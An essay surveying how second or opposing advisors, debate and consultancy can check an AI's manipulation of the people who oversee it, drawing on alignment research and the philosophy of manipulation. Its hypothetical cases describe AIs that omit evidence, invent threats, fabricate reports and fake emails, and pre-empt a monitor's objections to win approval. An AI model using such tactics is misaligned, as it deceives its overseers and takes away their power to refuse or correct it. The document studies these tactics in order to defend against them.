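# Second and Opposing Advisors as a Check on an AI's Influence over Its Overseers

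## How a second advisor is used to check an AI's influence

Human oversight of an AI system usually relies on an overseer, a person or group with the authority to approve or overrule what the system proposes and to cancel actions already under way. This arrangement assumes that overseers make up their own minds. But they often learn about a decision mainly from the AI that proposed it, and if that AI argues well enough to determine how they use their power to refuse, that power is little check on it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes AI influence over a human as a weak link in many other risks, including loss of control.

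One proposed check is to have overseers make the same decision with another source of advice present. Here, "the advising AI" means the AI whose influence is in doubt, and "the alternative advisor" means the other source, whichever side it takes.

An AI with good reasons should influence its overseer, so influence is not a problem in itself. The concern is manipulation, which works by deceiving people, pressuring them or bypassing their reasoning instead of giving them reasons. The line is hard to draw in practice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that there may be no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion. It gives the example of using facts selectively, which an AI can do to mislead an overseer without stating anything false.

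### An AI that asks to defer an inspection

Suppose an AI runs the pumps, reads the pressure sensors and plans maintenance for a city's water network. It asks the engineer on duty to approve deferring the inspection of a large main for six months. It says that pressure has been steady for a year, that the inspection would cut off supply to part of the city, and that the crew has a leak to repair elsewhere. All of that may be true, but the AI may have left out that two sensors on that main have given odd readings since spring. The engineer cannot dig up the pipe to check. She asks a couple of questions, gets fluent answers and approves.

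The utility could have brought in a weaker trusted model, an alternative advisor that is less capable than the advising AI but that its developers think unlikely to deceive. An older and smaller model would do. It reads the maintenance records and the proposal and writes its own assessment: the last inspection was four years ago, the manual recommends one every three, keep the date. Its contribution is a baseline, a picture of what the engineer decides on advice that nobody suspects of manipulation. The baseline may be a poor one, because the weaker model may not follow the advising AI's calculations and may recommend an inspection that the city really could do without. (Researchers also use trusted weaker models to supervise stronger ones directly, with no person to be persuaded.)

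The utility could instead have brought in an assigned opponent, an alternative advisor instructed to argue for countermanding the deferral whatever it would conclude by itself. It would look for the odd sensor readings and the damage a burst main would cause. The engineer should then hear the strongest case against deferral. Because the opponent would object even to a sensible deferral, she can learn only from what it finds, not from the fact that it objects. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) mentions earlier work that used a language model as devil's advocate against an AI's recommendation or a group's majority view.

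A capability gap between the advising AI and the alternative advisor hurts these two arrangements in different ways. A weaker trusted model that understands too little gives the engineer a misleading baseline. If an opponent understands too little, it misses the sensor readings and raises a weak objection that the advising AI easily rebuts, which may leave the engineer more confident than before.

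### Where the idea comes from

In *Advisor games*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an early version of this check as a game. A human judge has two advisors on a task too hard for the judge alone, such as diagnosing a disease. The friendly advisor wants the judge to do well, and the adversarial one wants the judge to do badly. Each proposes a decision. The judge questions both without knowing which is which, then has to accept one of the two proposals. A strategy succeeds if the judge does well however the adversarial advisor behaves.

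Christiano admits that the game has a glaring flaw. The friendly advisor can run an algorithm that already works, and the judge can find out which advisor ran it. When the two disagree about its output, they divide the calculation into smaller and smaller parts until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks. The judge then picks the right diagnosis without understanding anything about the patient. The judge no longer has to trust the advisor but still has to trust the algorithm, which the game was meant to avoid.

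He also considers letting the judge prefer whichever advisor has the simpler model that performs better on test cases. This may work when the advisors are perfectly matched, but he calls it "extremely brittle" because an adversarial advisor with a slightly better model defeats it. He thinks an adequate solution cannot assume that the friendly advisor is at least as capable as the adversarial one. In the water utility's case that assumption is false, since its trusted model is weaker by design.

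A related Arbital essay, *Adversarial collaboration*, helps show when such a game is needed. An employer whose staff are much cleverer than she is can still reward them by results if she can test the results, as with the layout of a computer chip. If she asks them to design an AI that will act on its own in the world, she has no clear test. The deferred inspection falls between these cases because the pipe will eventually show who was right, but the engineer has to decide before then.

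The best-known later version of this idea is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum contest in which two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One AI answers Alaska, and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would have been wrong to stop after any of the earlier statements, but doesn't have to consider every destination, because each AI has a reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case.

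The proposal rests on the claim that in such a contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support this claim with a theorem about ideal debaters, but they say experiments must determine whether it holds for human judges. They meant debate chiefly as a way to train AIs. A trained system could then answer without a debate, whereas the engineer needs the opposing advisor when she decides. Still, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) already described the 2018 proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI systems. Irving and colleagues also considered that a strong misaligned AI might talk a human into dangerous acts through text alone. They proposed keeping statements short, so that an attack needs many of them, and letting the opponent win by exposing the attempt. This protects the judge only if the opponent can recognise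 the attack.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) defined an AI as capable of "highly competent persuasion" if a person who is warned that it may be lying or manipulative, and who then talks to it for as long as they like, has about an even chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes put 15% on this becoming possible at least a year before AIs could plan over long periods, though she called her figures "very made-up". Her proposed remedies included machine-learning systems that distinguish manipulative content from informative content and filter what people see. She argued that people who adopt trustworthy filters before powerful persuaders arrive may keep their protection, while people who wait may find that whoever controls the persuaders also controls the filters.

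Others developed the idea of a detector into a training scheme. Developers would train one AI, in secure conditions, to persuade people of both true and false claims. Another AI would study its successes and describe the techniques in terms that people understand. The developers would then train small, limited detectors to spot those techniques, and deploy the detectors while keeping the persuader locked away. Such a detector would appeal to the water utility because it could judge how the advising AI argues without assessing the merits of the deferral, so it would not need to know much about water mains. The scheme has considerable drawbacks, however. A catalogue of techniques that work on people would be as useful to fraudsters as to engineers, and if some techniques are too subtle for people to grasp, nobody can verify that a detector has found them. Detectors might also miss a summary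 of a pipe's condition that is accurate but selective.

### Debate, consultancy and the judge

Debate now usually means a procedure in which two AIs, or people standing in for them, argue opposite sides before a judge who decides. In 2018, Irving and colleagues let both AIs choose what to argue, and even argue for the same answer, because the researchers did not want to reward either AI for fooling the human. Later experimenters have mostly assigned the sides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues assigned one expert to argue for the correct answer to a question about a short story and the other to argue for a wrong one.

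The judge, a person or weaker model, stands in for the overseer and decides after hearing the advisors. An experiment needs a judge who cannot work out the answer alone. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the experts reveal short quotations from it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead asked people about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know about, and had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue.

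Both experiments create a capability gap between advisor and judge, but neither sets out to create one between the advisors. Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides, and Michael and colleagues describe debate as a contest between equally capable experts. The utility with its older, smaller model has both gaps, so results from ordinary debate experiments are weaker evidence about its position than they first appear to be.

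Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one AI argue for one side. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and doubled its length limit so that each round contained as much argument as a debate round. They meant this setup to represent the worst case of a common training method in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the method teaches the model to sound truthful.

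Consultancy also resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a deployed system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as the engineer is when only the advising AI speaks to her. But the advice in consultancy experiments is wrong half the time, and nobody would run a water network on advice that unreliable, so the accuracy of judges in these experiments doesn't estimate how often the engineer errs.

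*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tests "double consultancy", a variant between a single advisor and a debate. The judge reads a case for each side, but neither advisor answers the other. Comparing this with debate separates the benefit of having two advisors from the benefit of having them rebut each other.

### Three ways to arrange the hearing

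In a follow-up hearing, the same overseer hears the alternative advisor after making a first decision. The engineer approves the deferral on Monday, hears the weaker trusted model or the assigned opponent on Tuesday, and decides again. A utility could do this with real decisions and a single engineer, and measure the survival rate, which is the share of approvals that still stand after the overseer has heard the alternative advisor. One problem is that the alternative advisor always speaks second, and earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously for this reason.

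In a joint hearing, both advisors are present and can answer each other, as in a debate. The engineer hears about the odd sensor readings and the advising AI's explanation of them in one sitting. This is probably the best arrangement for reaching a good decision, but it is less good for measuring influence, because nobody learns what she would have decided after hearing only one advisor. Asking for her opinion before and during the hearing helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues recorded what their judges believed before the debate. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, and they regard a debate as a failure if the judge still switches to whichever side spoke last when it ends.

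A randomised comparison assigns separate overseers to different advisors at random. Suppose 60 engineers from several utilities consider the same deferral. Of the 20 who hear only the advising AI, 16 approve it. Of the 20 who hear only the weaker trusted model, 9 approve, and of the 20 who hear the advising AI together with an assigned opponent, 12 approve. The approval rate is 35 percentage points higher with the advising AI alone than with the weaker model, and adding the opponent lowers it by 20 points, though that 20-point difference could easily be chance in groups this small. The 35 points measure the effect of the choice of advisor, which might come from manipulation or from better information.

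Neither of the other arrangements can measure that, because nobody can return a persuaded overseer to her earlier state. By Tuesday the engineer knows the AI's reasons and has signed an approval, and she may read the maintenance records with the AI's account of them in mind. Telling her to disregard what she heard does not make her forget it. If she approves again, her first approval may be part of the reason, and no one can tell how large a part.

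Experimenters already guard against a milder form of this. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question about any given story, so that information from one debate couldn't affect their judgment of another, and Carro and colleagues showed each person a single debate. Using a language model as the judge mostly avoids this problem because a researcher can restart the same model with an empty conversation, which is one reason experiments with models are much easier to run than experiments with people.

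Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, came close to a randomised comparison of this kind. Their 120 participants made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest while talking to an AI that had a hidden goal in half of the conversations. Some participants also received private warnings from a weaker model. The AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without the weaker model and 30.4% of the time with it. Honest assistants also lost influence, by 8.6 points, so part of the effect was general wariness. The study compared an extra advisor with none, and Wachowiak and colleagues say they cannot yet tell whether the content of the warnings protected people or whether any alert would have. Adding a group with a different advisor, or one whose alerts carried no content, would help to settle that.

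Even random assignment cannot undo influence that came before the experiment. Barnes observed that a persuader need not convince people permanently, as long as they come to trust it above other sources and return to it before the effect wears off. If the AI has run the city's network for three years, every engineer there has learned the state of the pipes from its reports. Random assignment would spread those engineers evenly across the groups, but the ones who heard only the weaker trusted model would still judge that model's advice by what the advising AI had taught them.

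## What it shows when an overseer still agrees

If an overseer hears the alternative advisor and approves the proposal again, that gives some reassurance, but it's not clear which of three things it supports. The decision may be correct, in that the proposal was the best option. The advising AI's influence may have made no difference, because she would have approved on other advice too. Or her choice may have been free, but only in the sense that she weighed the reasons herself and nobody manipulated her. People often confuse these three, though any of them can be true without the others.

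Suppose a manager oversees an AI that runs a company's servers. The AI asks her to let it install a security update tonight instead of waiting for Friday's test. The update is good, and she has already decided to say yes. The AI doesn't know that, so it invents a story about a break-in at a rival company. The story frightens her so much that she forgets her own reasons and approves out of fear. Her decision is correct, and she would have made it without the story, but she did not make it freely.

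Suppose instead that she had meant to wait, and the AI showed her a real flaw that attackers were already using. She would then have changed her mind because of the AI, but freely. A free choice can still be a bad one, and El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that honest persuasion can do harm when people lack information. For example, someone with good arguments may persuade you to give a child a nutritious meal when neither of you knows the child is allergic to it.

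### What counts as manipulation

Whether an overseer's approval was free depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. Robert Noggle surveys their answers in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). Most of the accounts he covers define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, hardly anything an advisor does in conversation counts, though subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum offer an influential, looser definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers an AI that exploits how people react to wording. For example, patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of people survive it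 than if she says that 10% die. The definition doesn't cover nagging or guilt trips, because people notice them.

Having to put the figure one way or the other doesn't by itself excuse the surgeon's choice. Noggle compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man is still at fault if he uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, an AI that writes summaries can be at fault for some of its omissions, even though it has to leave most facts out.

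According to the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, most obviously a false belief. Noggle's 1996 version also includes emotions that don't suit the situation and attention that dwells on something less relevant to the choice. The account probably gives the best description of what is wrong with an accurate but selective summary. It has trouble explaining charm, nagging and emotional blackmail, which need not trick anyone. Its supporters also disagree about whether the manipulator must regard the belief or reason as faulty. If so, an AI that has its facts wrong misinforms its overseer without manipulating her, but if an objective fault is enough, it does manipulate her.

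Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a physician who manipulates a patient by pressure. He lets her see that he will be upset if she doesn't take a drug, and she takes it to stay on good terms with him, though she isn't convinced that she needs it. An AI could similarly pressure an overseer by repeating a request after every refusal. Most philosophers who discuss such cases claim only that some manipulation works this way, so the pressure account is more an addition to the other accounts than a rival.

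An alternative advisor's options depend on the kind of manipulation. The advisor can counter trickery by supplying the missing fact, if it knows it. It has nothing to reveal about pressure, because the overseer already knows she is tired of the requests, though she may find it easier to refuse with someone on her side. Hidden influence is hard to counter because the advisor has to notice an effect on her that she doesn't notice herself. So a check that works well against false statements may do little against an AI that relies on persistence or wording.

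Massimo Renzo's account separates manipulation from error most clearly. He thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and that this can happen even when people do what they have reason to do, as long as they do it for the wrong reason. The frightened manager is an example. Noggle discusses a more sympathetic one, a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away helps her carry out her own decision, but helping her without manipulation would still have been better.

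Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with lost autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices. One reply is that people with false beliefs are less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. This reply is especially persuasive in the case of overseers, because an organisation asks for their approval in order to get their own assessment of the proposal, and approval without that assessment is of little use to it.

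An AI may not need to intend any of this. Noggle imagines an algorithm that tries out many versions of a screen and keeps those that lead more people to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It could end up with methods that everyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say the algorithm doesn't manipulate, because manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk's account would count it as manipulation, because he defines manipulation by a disregard for whether a method shows people real reasons. Training that rewards an advising AI whenever its overseer approves could lead it to similar methods.

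### When the overseer would have approved anyway

Some definitions of manipulation exclude the manager's case. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a means of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a proposed European ban on manipulative AI that would apply only if a technique causes a person to take a harmful decision that they "would not have otherwise taken". Their own definition has no such condition. It covers AI output that is likely to persuade people by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways that degrade how they decide. They distinguish harm caused by the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. The AI manipulated the manager by their definition, but only tried to by the other two, because she was going to approve anyway.

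The definition of manipulation determines what an evaluation should look for. If manipulation has to change the decision, researchers need to know what overseers would have decided with different advice. If a corrupt process is enough, they need to examine what the AI told people, including those who would have agreed with it anyway.

A thought experiment about moral responsibility shows how a choice can be free even though its outcome was never in doubt. Many philosophers have believed that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 Harry Frankfurt devised cases meant to refute this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives a version by John Martin Fischer, in which a surgeon called Black secretly puts a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows an inclination to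 vote for the Democrat, the device will make him vote for the Republican. Jones votes for the Republican for his own reasons, so the device only monitors him. He couldn't have voted otherwise, but the decision still seems to be his.

Suppose Black is replaced by an advising AI that can persuade its overseer to approve whenever she is about to refuse. As long as she leans towards approval, it gives her honest advice. In the original story, which *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells, Black similarly does nothing unless Jones is clearly going to decide against his wishes, because he prefers not to reveal himself. The overseer freely approves the proposals she liked from the start. An alternative advisor could check the record of every one of these approvals and find no manipulation, even though she has no effective power to refuse.

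A survival rate can't reveal the problem if it covers only decisions that were easy to approve. An evaluation should therefore include proposals that overseers are likely to reject at first.

Philosophers still argue about whether Frankfurt's cases refute the principle. Some find the cases too strange to tell us much about ordinary life, although one version needs only a car with dual controls, in which a learner steers right and the instructor would have steered right if she hadn't. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* raises an objection that matters more for oversight. It describes an "enabler" who stands ready to help an agent do something if needed, and argues that such a helper can affect what the agent is capable of without ever stepping in. An alternative advisor on call is much like an enabler. If its readiness to warn the overseer adds to her ability to refuse, then an AI's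 readiness to talk her out of refusing should count against that ability, even when the AI does nothing.

In another of Frankfurt's cases, as described in MIT OpenCourseWare notes, Black threatens Jones with dire consequences if he doesn't do something he has already decided to do. The threat may make no difference to Jones, or it may drive his earlier decision out of his mind. He does the same thing either way, so his action alone doesn't show which happened. Similarly, an overseer's approval alone doesn't show why she approved. Her account of her reasons might, but only if she remembers them accurately.

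The alternative advisor may also manipulate her. Suppose an assigned opponent tells the server manager about a hospital that lost its records after a hasty update, but leaves out that the hospital used different software. If she cancels tonight's update, the manipulation may have led her to abandon a decision that was free and correct. The opponent could also make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on its advice, a tactic included in the opening examples of Noggle's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An opponent that succeeds only when she rejects the proposal has the same incentive to manipulate her as an AI that succeeds only when she approves it.

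### How strong the evidence is

An overseer's agreement after hearing the alternative advisor can still be evidence that the approval was free. Courts make a related inference when they ask whether someone who signed a contract had independent advice. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often overseers stand by free approvals than by manipulated ones.

Let *p* be the chance, before the alternative advisor speaks, that manipulation produced the approval. Let *a* be the survival rate of manipulated approvals, and *b* the survival rate of free ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that manipulation produced an approval that has survived is

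*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The fraction is the share of all approvals that are manipulated and survive, divided by the share of all approvals that survive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, overseers give 1,000 approvals and manipulation produced 200 of them, so *p* is 0.2. After hearing the alternative advisor, overseers stand by 90% of the 800 free approvals, which is 720. If that advisor is a strong opponent, perhaps they stand by only 30% of the manipulated approvals, which is 60. Manipulation then accounts for 60 of the 780 remaining approvals, so the overseers' continued agreement lowers the chance that an approval was manipulated from 20% to about 8%.

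A weak opponent, one that misses most of what the advising AI left out, might leave 85% of the manipulated approvals standing. Then 170 of the 890 surviving approvals, or about 19%, would be manipulated. The overseers have still heard an opposing case and agreed again, but the chance that an approval was manipulated has barely changed.

The calculation for withdrawn approvals is similar, with 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* in place of *a* and *b*. The strong opponent persuades overseers to withdraw 140 manipulated approvals and 80 free ones, so about 64% of the withdrawn approvals were manipulated. The weak opponent persuades them to withdraw 30 manipulated approvals and 80 free ones, so about 27% were manipulated. Even with the strong opponent, more than a third of the overseers who changed their minds had made a free choice the first time.

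The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so even a very persuasive opponent can provide little evidence. The table keeps *p* at 0.2 and adds two more invented cases.

| Alternative advisor | *a* | *b* | Chance of manipulation if the approval survives | Chance of manipulation if the overseer withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent | 0.30 | 0.90 | 8% | 64% |
| Weak opponent | 0.85 | 0.90 | 19% | 27% |
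| Opponent that talks people out of most decisions | 0.30 | 0.40 | 16% | 23% |
| Opponent whose objections the advising AI has already answered | 0.95 | 0.80 | 23% | 6% |

The opponent that talks people out of most decisions overturns manipulated approvals as often as the strong opponent does. But it also overturns most freely given approvals, perhaps by manipulating people itself, so a withdrawn approval is weak evidence of earlier manipulation. In the last case, the advising AI has told the overseers what the opponent will say and why it is wrong. The overseers it manipulated are then less likely to change their minds than those who decided freely, so continued agreement is a reason for slightly more suspicion.

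An approval that survives an opponent's objections may be better evidence that the decision is correct than that it was made freely, because an opponent can find more to object to in a bad proposal. Suppose half of the 200 manipulated approvals are for sound proposals and half for unsound ones. The opponent gets 90 of the unsound approvals withdrawn but only 10 of the sound ones, which leaves 100 manipulated approvals among 820 survivors. Although the opponent has stopped nearly all the harmful decisions, the chance that a surviving approval was manipulated has fallen only from 20% to about 12%. That may satisfy a company that only wants its servers to work, but it is less satisfactory if the worry is that the AI can get approval for whatever it likes, including something worse next month.

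Nobody knows *a* for an AI in use, because that would require knowing which approvals it had manipulated. Researchers can estimate it by instructing an AI to manipulate overseers in an exercise and counting the approvals that survive, but the AI in use may be better at manipulation than the one in the exercise. Someone who thinks *a* is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.85 should use the average, 0.575, which gives a chance of about 14% that a surviving approval was manipulated.

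The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, *p*. Suppose manipulation produces only 2% of approvals. If the overseer still agrees after hearing a strong opponent, the chance that manipulation produced her approval falls below 1%. If she withdraws, it rises to only about one in eight, so a company that treated every withdrawal as proof of manipulation would be wrong about seven times out of eight.

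All of these calculations treat each approval as either manipulated or free. Shlomo Cohen argues that no clear boundary exists, because influence can be more or less manipulative depending on features such as how hidden it is and how far it exploits a person's weaknesses. Researchers who count manipulated approvals have to choose a cutoff, and *p*, *a* and *b* will all change with it.

### What a randomised comparison adds

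Researchers who run a randomised comparison don't need to estimate how often manipulated approvals survive. Suppose they divide 100 overseers at random into two groups of 50. One group hears only the advising AI, and 45 approve the proposal. The other also hears the alternative advisor, and 30 approve.

The approval rates are 90% and 60%, a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 8 points. A 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors in each direction runs from about 14 to about 46 points. The true effect could be moderate or very large, but it is unlikely to be zero.

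Because people were assigned to groups at random, the difference measures the effect of hearing the alternative advisor as well as the AI. To measure the AI's influence compared with no advice, researchers would need a group that heard neither. The 30-point difference is also a net effect. In a group of 50, it could mean that the alternative advisor led 15 people to refuse who would otherwise have approved, or that it led 18 to refuse and 3 to approve.

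The difference between 45 approvals in one group and 30 in the other doesn't show which advisor, if either, misled people. The alternative advisor may have saved 15 overseers from manipulation if the proposal was unsound, or frightened them out of a good decision if it was sound. It's also possible that neither advisor misled anyone, and that the alternative advisor mentioned a risk that some reasonable people take more seriously than others.

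Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by using proposals whose merits they already know. They can then see whether the alternative advisor improved decisions, but not whether it argued fairly, since an advisor can manipulate people into a correct decision. To judge fairness, they have to examine what the advisors said and ask overseers why they decided as they did.

A difference of zero would also be ambiguous. The advising AI may have persuaded people with good reasons that no opponent could answer. The alternative advisor may have been too weak to change anyone's mind, or may have colluded with the AI. Or the overseers may have been like the server manager, who would have approved no matter what anyone told her, but whom the AI still manipulated.

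### Would an opponent be enough against a very persuasive AI?

Whether an overseer's agreement is good evidence depends heavily on how the overseer responds when a capable opponent contradicts the advising AI. Rushing (2026) argues in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* that such contradiction may not help much. The post is about AIs that outperform people at every remote work task and make AI research a hundred times faster. It assumes that these AIs are trying hard to convince people of particular falsehoods.

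Rushing imagines a busy politician whose AI wants her to believe that a longtime advisor is secretly undermining her. She once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs and the AI spent hours helping her recover politically. Now her chief of staff remarks that the advisor has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report with graphs showing that his foreign policy suggestions were consistently bad. It also amplifies emails from constituents, some of them fake, demanding action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives her the worst counterarguments available.

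In this story the AI wins because it has earned her trust by being right about other things and because it controls much of what she sees, not because it is eloquent. An opponent who arrives at the end of the month has to overcome both advantages in one conversation. Rushing thinks she may count the opposing case as one argument against many. If two AIs accuse each other in front of her, she might realise that one is lying, but she might also begin to distrust both, attach herself to one of them or blame the dispute on the mistakes AIs sometimes make. Rushing also expects politicians who distrust their AIs to work more slowly and lose out to those who trust theirs, which gives her a practical reason to keep believing her own.

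Rushing doubts that such AIs could persuade people that 1 + 1 = 3, and thinks they wouldn't need to. The post doesn't dismiss opposing advisors, since it recommends putting AIs with conflicting goals in a position to catch each other's lies. But if its account is right, *a* could be close to *b* even for an opponent as capable as the advising AI, and an overseer's continued agreement would then be almost worthless as evidence.

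A commenter replied, with low confidence, that these AIs would be in much the same position as human technical advisors. Such advisors often exaggerate threats from their own field or let their politics affect their advice. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, which causes real problems but hasn't destroyed democracies. A finance minister who knows that admirals always want more ships can discount what they say, ask the treasury to respond, and leave the budget unchanged if she is still unsure.

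The commenter thought the comparison holds as long as decision-makers don't have to defer to their advisors on a massive scale. They might have to if they no longer understood the issues even with adversarial advisors, and if simple default actions became catastrophic. The commenter also expected developers to restrict what AIs say about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned, which would limit the damage.

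Rushing answered that a powerful AI would combine the roles of executive assistant and trusted advisor. Biased human advisors have struggled to influence many decision-makers at once, and those decision-makers still did nearly all the important thinking about whether the advice was true and what the advisor stood to gain. An AI that summarises their documents and conversations would do part of that thinking for them. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable AIs, but thought it misleading to call this persuasion, because the temptation comes from the AIs' competence. The two had partly been imagining different AIs; the commenter had somewhat less capable ones in mind.

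For overseers who can still follow the arguments, the commenter has the better case. Governments have long experience of managing biased experts, while Rushing's historical evidence is thin. The main example is tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe but had money at stake. But in the governments that managed biased experts, the admiral didn't also write the treasury's reply and choose which parts of it the minister read. An alternative advisor restores something like that separation only if it has its own access to the facts and can reach the overseer without going through the advising AI.

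The commenter's condition about default actions is just as important. The server manager can wait until Friday if she is unsure whom to believe, and a mistaken refusal delays her by only a few days. But if attackers are already inside the network, waiting may be the worst thing she can do. An AI that wanted her approval would therefore have a strong reason to tell her that the network was under attack.

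## Mathematical models of competing advisors

The calculations above assumed how often approvals survive an opponent's objections. Mathematical models instead start from assumptions about what the advisors know and want and what the judge can check, then derive whether the judge reaches the right answer. These models differ in a way that matters a great deal for an assigned opponent. Computer scientists have mostly modelled debates in which the judge can check at least one small step of an argument. Economists have mostly modelled advice that the listener can't check at all, from experts who want her to decide a particular way.

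### How a weak judge can decide a hard question

Suppose an AI calculates that an old bridge can carry heavier lorries and asks the city's engineer to raise the weight limit. The calculation has a million steps, too many for her to check. The AI writes down the result of every step, and an opposing AI points to one that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, if there is one. The engineer then checks only that step, as the judge could in Christiano's game.

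This procedure is called cross-examination. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read no more than log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a calculation made of *s* simple logical operations. She reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which operation the opponent picked, one bit for its claimed result and two for its inputs. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits.

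In 2018, Irving and colleagues analyzed a judge who can solve only problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If one advisor gives her a solution to check, such as a completed sudoku, she can also deal with many harder problems. They proved that with two debaters who play optimally, she can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems needing only a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an astronomical amount of time.

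Working out whether a player can force a win in certain board games is a problem of this kind. She can force a win if she has a move that leaves her with another good move whatever her opponent replies, and so on to the end of the game. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes debate in the same way. The advisor with the right answer has an argument that leaves it with a further argument whatever its opponent replies, and so on until the judge can check the outcome herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that even for problems of this kind, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, though the debate may be very long.

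These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited ability. In the bridge example the opponent only has to repeat the calculation, which a weaker AI might manage. On harder questions it needs a good reply to every argument, and if it can't find one, the judge may follow the rules and still approve a false claim. The 2018 theorem therefore gives little assurance to an overseer whose weaker trusted model has to oppose a much more capable AI. Lechner and colleagues add that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computing power than in what it has learned about the world. An AI that has studied thousands of ageing bridges may know something about old steel that it can't break down into steps a judge can check.

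### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Now suppose the AI argues for the higher limit with a thousand separate claims about the bridge, all plausible. The opponent is sure the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because a similar bridge failed under a lighter load, but it can't tell which claim is false. The first AI may not know either, since it may have kept generating arguments until one supported the higher limit. If asked to name the false claim, the opponent can only guess, with a one in a thousand chance of being right. The engineer can't distinguish this opponent from one objecting to a sound argument.

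Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Barnes described the problem in 2020. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls it a major obstacle because it defeats the earlier protocols even when the two AIs are equally capable.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a partial repair in 2023, called doubly-efficient debate. It lets an honest AI win with a moderate amount of computing, even against an opponent with far more. This works only if people could settle the question by following written instructions of reasonable length, using their own judgement at certain steps. If the city has a manual that leads from measurements to a weight limit, the AIs can argue about whether the calculation followed it. The repair doesn't apply if the AI reached its figure by a method that nobody can write down.

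*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covers a broader class of problems. One AI breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The breakdown must be stable, meaning that small errors in these estimates don't overturn the conclusion about the original claim. Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and that the honest opponent may need a different and complicated strategy for each way of cheating.

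Their own protocol removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it, and the advising AI says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the AI is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent that checks one of the 66 at random has a better than one in four chance of finding an error. But if the AI says only that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find that mistake. The protocol therefore lets the opponent win at once by showing that the argument is this sensitive to its parts.

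Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by ρ, which is about 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim. If the AI breaks claims into smaller ones through *d* levels, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in ρ^*d* chance of catching a lie. When each claim splits into 99 at each of three levels, there are 970,299 small claims at the bottom, but the chance per run is still 1 in 64. About 190 runs would catch a lie with 95% probability. Each run ends with a person judging one small claim, so this takes far more human time than the 23 bits that all-powerful debaters need. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it.

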